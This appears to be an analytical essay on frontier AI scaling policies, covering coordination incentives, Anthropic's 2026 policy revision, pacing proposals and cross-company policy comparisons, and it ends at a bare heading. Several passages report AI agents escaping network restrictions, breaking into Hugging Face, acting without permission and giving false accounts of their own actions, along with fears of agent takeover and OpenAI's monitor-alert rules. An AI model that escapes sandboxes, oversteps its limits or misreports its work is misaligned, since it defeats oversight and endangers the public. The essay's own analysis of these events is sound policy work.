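A promise to adopt safeguards "only if others do" can leave everyone without them, even if everyone would prefer to have them. Suppose companies A and B each have a 10% chance of losing control of their AI. Strong safeguards would cut a company's risk to 2% but delay it by six months. The table shows the chance that at least one company loses control.

| | B has strong safeguards | B does not |
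|---|---|---|
| **A has strong safeguards** | 4% | 12% |
| **A does not** | 12% | 19% |

Suppose both companies would accept the delay to bring the total risk down to 4%, but neither wants to fall behind alone. Each promises to adopt the safeguards once it has strong evidence that the other has. If neither has them at the start, each waits for the other, so both keep their promises and the risk stays at 19%.

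If both companies start with the safeguards in place, each has reason to keep them, and the risk stays at 4%. The change of baseline in Anthropic's policy therefore matters a great deal. Under the older arrangement, companies start with strong safeguards and keep them unless a rival relaxes its own. If they start with weaker safeguards instead, improvement depends on one company strengthening its own first and accepting a disadvantage. The older arrangement can still fail by mistake, for example if A hears a false report that B has relaxed its safeguards and relaxes its own in response.

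Verification would make such mistakes less likely. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 50% chance that B is careful. All careful companies claim to have strong safeguards, but so do 60% of careless ones. After hearing B's claim, A should raise its estimate only to:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%

If an independent inspector approves 95% of careful companies and only 5% of careless ones, an approval should raise A's estimate from 50% to 95%. A would then have the strong evidence its policy requires.

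However, an inspector cannot approve safeguards that don't exist yet. If each company is still waiting for the other to go first, inspections will only confirm that neither has acted. The companies also need a way to act at the same time, such as an agreement to adopt the safeguards on the same day and let inspectors check both. Each could then act on the other's commitment without having to go first.

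Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. This could give competitors the evidence they need about Anthropic. But Anthropic's promises to delay depend on evidence about its competitors, so those companies would have to admit inspectors too. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026, as The Indian Express reports, but opening their records to inspectors would be a much larger step.

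If Karnofsky is right that some competitors would rather win than have everyone hold back, verification won't change their minds, though it would still be useful to know who they are. The careful companies would then need a rule that binds the others. This is why Anthropic says its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a safety argument and whether that argument was good enough.

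### The dispute over the old promise

Anthropic began its October 2024 policy by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many people took this as an unconditional promise to stop if necessary.

Critics of the 2026 rewrite said that people had relied on that promise, including when deciding where to work. Some recalled Anthropic employees telling them that the policy was binding and that they should hold the company to account. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the rule that it would stop if the safeguards were missing. They argued that such a rule was never a commitment if a company could remove it when it became expensive. Some also pointed out that Anthropic's leaders had a financial interest in continuing.

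Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had specifically mentioned competitors who did not follow similar rules. He conceded that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he had seen few examples of who had promised what to whom, or of plans that people had based on such a promise. He also denied that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, since he had begun pushing for the revision a year earlier and it had taken a lot of work.

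He wanted people to judge the changes on their merits. He thought a rigid promise made before anyone understands the situation can force a company to do something costly that makes nobody safer.

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, but decided that honesty about the policy's limits was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also thought the company had failed to correct a widespread misunderstanding, and worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything like Risk Reports. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deployed models above a certain level of ability.

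The old footnote supports Karnofsky on one point, because the promise was conditional. But the condition was that a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic did not claim that this had happened. Karnofsky considered waiting until it did, but decided against it because he thought a last-minute exception would teach other companies to abandon their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. That is a reasonable argument for changing the policy early and openly. Changing it early also meant that Anthropic withdrew the promise without first having to show that any particular rival was dangerous.

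## Should policy set the pace of development directly?

The promise that Anthropic withdrew in 2026 was a conditional stop, which leaves a company free to scale at any speed as long as its safeguards are ready in time. A speed limit would apply even when the safeguards were ready. It could be a minimum wait between models, a cap on growth in training compute, or an agreement among rivals to slow down together.

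A conditional stop depends on tests for dangerous abilities, and by 2026 these tests were often inconclusive. To enforce a minimum wait, an inspector mainly needs the relevant dates and a definition of which models must wait. But a wait also delays harmless models, and it may end before the safeguards for a dangerous model are ready.

### The 2023 dispute over pauses

In 2023 Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and many others signed an open letter that asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign. Some AI ethics researchers, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, opposed the letter because they thought it ignored present misuse in favour of hypothetical threats.

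Soon after the first scaling policies came out, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger argued that they were "pauses done right". He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should press companies to write that condition into their policies. A company would then stop only if its models became dangerous, and would know what it had to do before starting again.

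Critics saw the policies as a way to keep scaling. A company that wrote its own thresholds would go ahead by default, and anyone who wanted it to stop would first have to show that a model had crossed a threshold. Some also worried about the gaps between tests. Under Anthropic's fourfold trigger, a model with three times the training compute of the last one tested could train for up to three months before anyone had to test it.

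Hubinger's argument depends on companies keeping their conditions even when doing so is expensive. Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards in time, which is what a conditional stop should encourage. But in 2026 it dropped the general rule for stopping, so the critics had reason to doubt that the rule would hold.

### The proposals of 2026

The idea of a slowdown returned in 2026, this time from employees of the leading AI companies. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, they published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports that more than 1,200 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta signed it, including senior executives. Willison (2026) gives a slightly later count of 1,324.

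In their open letter, employees of frontier US AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that it could be slowed if necessary (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI backed the request as a company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argued that companies and governments had to prepare early because they might be unable to coordinate by the time they needed to slow down. Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden" against new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

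By September, Amodei thought the time had come to pace frontier AI development, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

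He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, so he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps:

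- Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

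24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* lists the levels of international agreement that Amodei had in mind. The easiest were bans on clearly dangerous uses and joint testing before release. Next was a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and last was a general slowdown or temporary halt, which he thought unlikely soon because countries could cheat.

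None of this set a numerical pace. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that Altman said "pace" meant going more slowly than companies otherwise could, not stopping. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed the call but doubted that research would slow down. He thought companies could keep new abilities from the public, but doing so would do little about automated research, which happens inside the companies.

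*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a possible law. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes its five parts. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. After training a powerful new model, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a more advanced one. Companies would also have to meet specified safety standards before advancing their models further.

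Only the waiting period limits speed directly. The power to block a model and the final requirement are conditional stops, much like those in the early scaling policies, but with a government to enforce them.

OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company wanted limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could be, which society could relax as safeguards and human abilities improved. These limits would cap a system's ability, however slowly a company reached that level. OpenAI also proposed a series of thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The first would mainly require them to show that people could still monitor their models.

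The proposals differ in what would set them off and who would check.

| Proposal | Trigger | Required action | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Left open | Build the tools for a slowdown | Left open |
| Amodei, September | Limits that companies and governments agree on | Slow the growth of capabilities | Evaluators inside each company |
| Amodei, November: thresholds | A model reaches a set level without matching safeguards | The government can block it | A government agency or licensed testers |
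| Amodei, November: waiting period | A company finishes training a powerful new model | Keep it out of capability research for 60 to 90 days | Evaluators inside the company could |
| OpenAI, November | A model reaches a set level of ability | Show adequate safeguards before going further | Not specified |

OpenAI suggested basing its thresholds on perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss, alongside other tests. Those tests would have to measure the gains from reinforcement learning, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect them.

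### What a 75-day wait would do

The middle of Amodei's range is 75 days. The effect of such a wait depends on how much the new model would have sped up the work. Suppose researchers work *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During the wait they carry on with the old model, so they don't lose the whole period:

added delay = length of wait × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model makes them 1.5 times as fast, they spend 75 days on work that would have taken 50 with it, and lose 25 days. If they can't make any progress without the new model, they lose all 75. The table shows the results for a company that would otherwise produce a new model every six months and for one that would do so every two.

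| Effect of the new model on research | Six-month cycle (180 days) | Two-month cycle (60 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 205 days (14% longer) | 85 days (42% longer) |
| 3 times as fast | 230 days (28% longer) | 110 days (83% longer) |
| No progress without it | 255 days (42% longer) | 135 days (125% longer) |

Proportionally, the wait slows the two-month cycle three times as much. It also sets the company back further when each model helps more in building the next. If a model made research only 1.1 times as fast, the wait would set the company back about a week. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because the wait has its largest effect when self-improvement is strongest.

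The wait would not restore the old pace, however. If AI shortened a company's cycle from six months to two, its pace would triple. With the wait, the cycle would take 85 to 135 days, so the company would still move 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast as it did with a six-month cycle. Common Dreams quotes a similar criticism from Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, who said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

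The wait also wouldn't quickly add up to the extra year that Amodei wants. If research stopped completely during each wait, the delays would total a year after about five generations of models. If research continued, but without a new model that would have made it 1.5 times as fast, reaching a year would take about fifteen generations.

A company could also adapt to the rule by training fewer but larger models, so that each wait came before a bigger jump, or by improving its models in steps so small that no version counted as a powerful new model. To prevent the use of small steps to avoid waiting, a law could compare each model with the last one that had to wait, much as Anthropic's 2025 testing rule compared each model with the last fully tested one.

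Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it applies to each model that "advances the frontier". By the same calculation, the wait would lengthen a two-month cycle by 5 to 14 days. It gives staff some time to study a new model before that model contributes to the next one, but it hardly changes the pace.

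### Can outsiders verify a slowdown?

Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day rule, so someone has to decide which research counts as safety. Much of it could also count as capabilities work. A tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning, for example, might make the model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic makes this decision itself, and that Amodei does not say in his essay whether anyone checks that the 14-day rule is followed or logs how staff use the model.

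Embedded evaluators could check whether a company is observing the wait, but only if they can see which model runs on which project. Amodei modelled them on the supervisors who work inside some banks, and wanted them to be free to publish their main findings. OpenAI promised the same kind of access. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access that "employee-like" suggests, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

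David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, disputes that METR is independent. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR takes no payment from the companies but depends on them for access. This objection would apply less to government inspectors, and under Amodei's November plan an agency could do the testing itself.

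### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks told Amodei and Altman in September to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that they were the frontier, so they needed neither permission nor an exemption from competition law, and that the risk of lawsuits already gave them good reason to be careful. If they did nothing until they got the rules they wanted, he said, he would take the whole campaign as a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

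He repeated the charge after the November essay. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes him as saying that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which large companies can absorb but which don't work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

This is a serious objection to rules that cover everyone, but Anthropic had proposed exempting small developers. Its proposals for governments, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by developers that have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Tech Trenches raises the harder case of a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would face the same costs as the leaders with much less money. But the waiting period might help such a company. If Congress used the wording of Anthropic's own rule, the wait would apply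 only to models that advance the frontier, so a company still catching up would not have to wait.

Sacks was right that each company could slow down alone, and both have since done so for short periods. But Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that competitors planning a joint slowdown risk breaking US antitrust law if they discuss how fast each will move. The article treats Amodei's request for government help as evidence for Sacks's case. The antitrust risk could equally be a reason for Congress to set the limit, since the companies would then be obeying a law rather than making a deal with one another. The article also complained that the September essay ignored product liability. In November Amodei wrote that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from liability.

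Anthropic's lobbying gives more reason for suspicion. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. Tech Trenches reports that under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the November essay very good but noted that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. As a test, he proposed that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

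### Losing ground to China

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Freedom Bunker reports his estimate that leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their speed and US companies lost 75 days with each generation, a six-month lead would be gone during the third generation. If US companies lost 25 days with each generation instead, the lead would last for seven generations.

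Slower progress in the US would probably slow Chinese companies too, to the extent that they learn from American models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to protect the US lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and by preventing theft and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). These measures might make up for the delay, but they also make it harder to get China to cooperate.

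Neither government welcomed the September plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance. In his second essay, Amodei does credit the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The US companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but Congress had passed no new law by early December, according to Ya Libnan.

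### Those who want a full halt

Other critics think a slowdown is far too little. Common Dreams quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

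Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object to approving models one at a time. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become, so official approval might only make a dangerous project look safe. The poor record of tests for dangerous abilities supports their argument. The same uncertainty would make it hard to decide when to end a halt, as Hubinger argued in 2023.

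In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reports that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they did not all want a halt.

Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but concedes to critics that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi replies that this influence doesn't justify the added speed if even the best company's practices are inadequate. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every country and company, since fear of China would then be no reason to oppose it. Amodei has said only that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

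### What has delayed models so far

The companies themselves decided on the delays of 2026, mostly after an incident or a bad test result. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express.

On September 20, an agent that OpenAI was training, and that was supposed to work offline, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. It later said the halt had a "real competitive cost", and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

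Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In tests it sometimes acted without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave a false account of what it had done.

The model's behaviour had worsened as its abilities improved. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks, but that OpenAI was struggling to make agents persistent without making them overstep their limits. A threshold for dangerous abilities might not have caught this, since OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI held back only the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and planned to keep refining the underlying model.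 It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic's latest delay pushed pretraining of its next model back at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also paused general releases of new frontier models.

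Six weeks is a substantial delay if rivals are only a few months behind. But as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic told investors in a prospectus in October that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there can have legal consequences. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could confirm the original date and the new one.

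## How do the companies' policies compare?

METR has published the fullest comparison of the companies' scaling policies. It identifies nine common components, records which ones each policy contains, and quotes what each company has written about them, but it does not grade the policies. The first edition, in August 2024, covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The December 2025 edition covers twelve companies and adds the matching passages from the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53.

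| Component | Policies that have it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
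| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Six companies have policies with all nine components: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. The policies agree most on general duties and least on what would make a company stop and how thoroughly it must look for danger.

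These counts don't measure how strong the commitments are. The only halting condition that METR quotes from NVIDIA is a remark about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", and it is counted the same as Microsoft's promise to pause over any risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

### What the main policies cover

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their policies since METR made its list. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 version but otherwise follows METR's list, so Google DeepMind's risk areas are those of version 3.0. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

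| Company | Version | Risk areas | Is AI research a tracked risk? | Does any threshold depend on pace? | Can rivals change the requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Yes | Yes, a doubled pace | Yes, careful rivals can raise them |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Yes | Yes, a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Yes, a careless rival can lower them |
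| Google DeepMind | 3.0, revised in 2026 | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Yes | Yes, "substantially" faster progress | Yes, for some safeguards |
| Meta | 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | No, but tests take it into account | No | Yes, if a rival's model already enables the same attack |
| Microsoft | On METR's 2025 list | CBRN, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Yes, under autonomy | Only together with full automation | Not through its thresholds |
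| Amazon | On METR's 2025 list | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated research | Yes | No | Yes, if a rival's model is a publicly available tool |
| xAI | August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | No | No | Not through its numerical limits |

Chemical or biological weapons are the most widely shared concern, covered by eleven of the twelve policies METR reviewed. The exception is Cohere's, which concentrates on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination. Only six of the twelve track automated AI research.

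Only four of the twelve policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, have a threshold that a model or a company can cross through faster progress alone. If AI tripled the pace of progress without fully replacing researchers, that alone would cross no threshold in the other eight. Naver, a South Korean company, responds to growth only by bringing forward its next test.

Amazon's entry in the last column follows from how the company measures danger. Its weapons threshold concerns the help a model gives beyond "other publicly available research or tools", with no fixed year for comparison. If a competitor released a model that gave the same help, Amazon could argue that its own model added nothing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons prevent this by using fixed years for comparison.

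OpenAI deliberately leaves some dangers out of its main rules. It tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. It puts others, such as a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, into a separate group for research. A drawback is that a danger can stay outside the main rules because nobody yet knows how to measure it.

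A company may have a second document that a comparison of scaling policies alone would miss. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for the new laws, also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published its own compliance framework in December 2025.

### Companies without a policy

Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and twelve had published a policy by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two had published something narrower. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

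None of the twelve policies came from 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI or any other Chinese developer. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a policy. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals depends on evidence that is harder to gather when developers don't publish policies.

### How outsiders grade the policies

The most detailed grades come from SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The possible scores are 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% if it addresses it moderately well and 100% if it could hardly do better. Firm promises earn more than phrases such as "we may consider".

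The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, so Anthropic's overall score is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4, or about 34%.

| Company | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
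| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

I would not read much into the order.

Without the governance group, OpenAI would lead Anthropic, with about 33% to 29%, and Meta and Google DeepMind would tie. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped G42 write its policy, which came third.

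The low scores are more informative than the ranking. No company states what probability of catastrophe it would consider unacceptable, though some put figures on the harm. xAI uses more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, while OpenAI uses thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would still score only 54%, but that is three times the median, and competitors have already published every one of those provisions.

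Other graders also assess what companies do outside their policies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, uses 33 indicators in six areas for its AI Safety Index, which ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, the reverse of SaferAI's order. AI Lab Watch, a site that scores AI companies on safety, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit wording, since Google DeepMind's policy leaves more to the company's discretion. Academics have proposed simpler rubrics. One by Alaga and colleagues (2024) has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and one by Titus (2024) has nine broad criteria, such as clarity and robustness. Neither paper applies its rubric to the companies.

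### One score, step by step

One of SaferAI's 65 criteria covers how often a company tests its models. Anthropic's 2025 policy required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. One researcher scored this passage, and two others checked the score against the other companies' scores. Anthropic received 100% because it was the only company to specify both a fixed interval and an amount of growth in compute. Seven of the twelve companies received 10% or less.

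Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 90%. Naver aims to test for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. For that risk, its rule is stricter than Anthropic's, because at 35-fold yearly growth the three-month test would come well before Anthropic's fourfold trigger. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not whether it is well designed.

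The 100% counted toward Anthropic's 64% for monitoring its models' abilities, which counted toward its 41% for treating risks and, in turn, its overall 34%. But the 100% was for the fourfold trigger, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished its assessment. If all 65 criteria counted equally, lowering this score to 50% would take about 0.8 points off the total, which is most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

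Classifying the policies also takes judgement. METR lists xAI among the companies with no condition for halting development, but SaferAI gives xAI 50% on that criterion, the joint highest score, because the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. SaferAI also finds that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a minimum refusal rate. xAI's limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions looks very much like such a standard, though SaferAI may have treated it as a measure of risk instead.

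### The same words for different levels

For biological weapons, OpenAI and Microsoft both apply their "High" level to a model that helps someone with some scientific training make a known weapon, but OpenAI calls such a person a "novice" and Microsoft calls them "medium-skilled". Microsoft keeps its "Critical" level for help to people with less skill, or to experts working on highly dangerous new threats. A reader who matched the policies by the word "novice" would wrongly pair OpenAI's "High" level with Microsoft's "Critical" level.

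The meaning of "Critical" varies even more in cybersecurity. A model reaches Amazon's Critical threshold if it lets a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. That is close to OpenAI's High level. OpenAI reserves Critical for models that can, for instance, break into many well-protected systems with no human help. So Amazon's promise not to deploy a Critical model without safeguards takes effect at a much lower level of capability than the same promise would at OpenAI.

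The required response differs as well. OpenAI can release a High model once its safeguards are sufficiently good. Meta can't release a "high" risk model until it has reduced the risk to "moderate". The two rules might have the same effect in practice, but the companies don't define "sufficiently" and "moderate" well enough for anyone to tell.

### Text and conduct

A company can act more or less cautiously than its policy requires, so comparing only the texts can miss what companies do. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its 2025 policy listed them only as a subject for investigation. It still kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at hacking.

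OpenAI's case is more mixed. On August 7, 2026, it determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which its policy calls for a halt to development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many other tasks stopped until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, though some Astra training already met the new standards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model was Critical. The response disrupted major training work but was only partial, and it is unclear from the policy's wording whether "might have reached" was enough to require a full halt.

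Reading the policy would not have revealed the worst lapse. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, but it still applied the 2025 version to Astra in September.

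Promises about security deserve particular caution. Eleven of the twelve policies promise to protect model weights, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did worst on protecting weights. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, which outsiders can check much more easily.

### The case for exact wording

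Exact rules can be badly chosen, and companies can drop them. Both are arguments against graders rewarding such rules. xAI's policy, for example, sets its limit for deployment at a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone can check this rule, but it guarantees almost nothing, because a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

But its weakness is obvious only because xAI gave a number. If the company had promised "an acceptable level of honesty", readers might have assumed something much better. Exact wording also lets readers see when a company weakens its policy. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds that the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, scored above the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

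OpenAI provided a better example in August 2026, when, according to Help Net Security, it set a rule for responding to alerts from its new monitoring system. The system adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A month later, an agent in training reached a public chatbot. The alert came in time, but the run continued for hours. The rule seems to have covered that run, in which case OpenAI met the time limit for the alert but missed the one for the pause. The two limits let outsiders judge whether OpenAI reacted quickly, instead of relying on its word.

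Vague standards can also hide how little a company has promised. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 policy clearly better than the old one, but objects that it generally does not say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The article therefore concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment", however many safeguards it lists.

Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own policy. This gives exact promises some force, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid them, because a promise to do what is "appropriate" is hard to violate. Public grades counter that incentive a little by marking companies down for vagueness. Independent audits, which SaferAI credits on some criteria, could do more, because an auditor with access can check what a company does even where its public policy is vague.

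Companies have a much better excuse for being vague about unsettled science, such as the level at which a model becomes dangerous, than about who makes a decision, by what date, and what they must publish afterwards. Governance is also where they could improve most by copying one another. A policy with the best existing provisions would score 75%, while the median policy scores 20%.

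## How are scaling policies revised, and who checks the changes?

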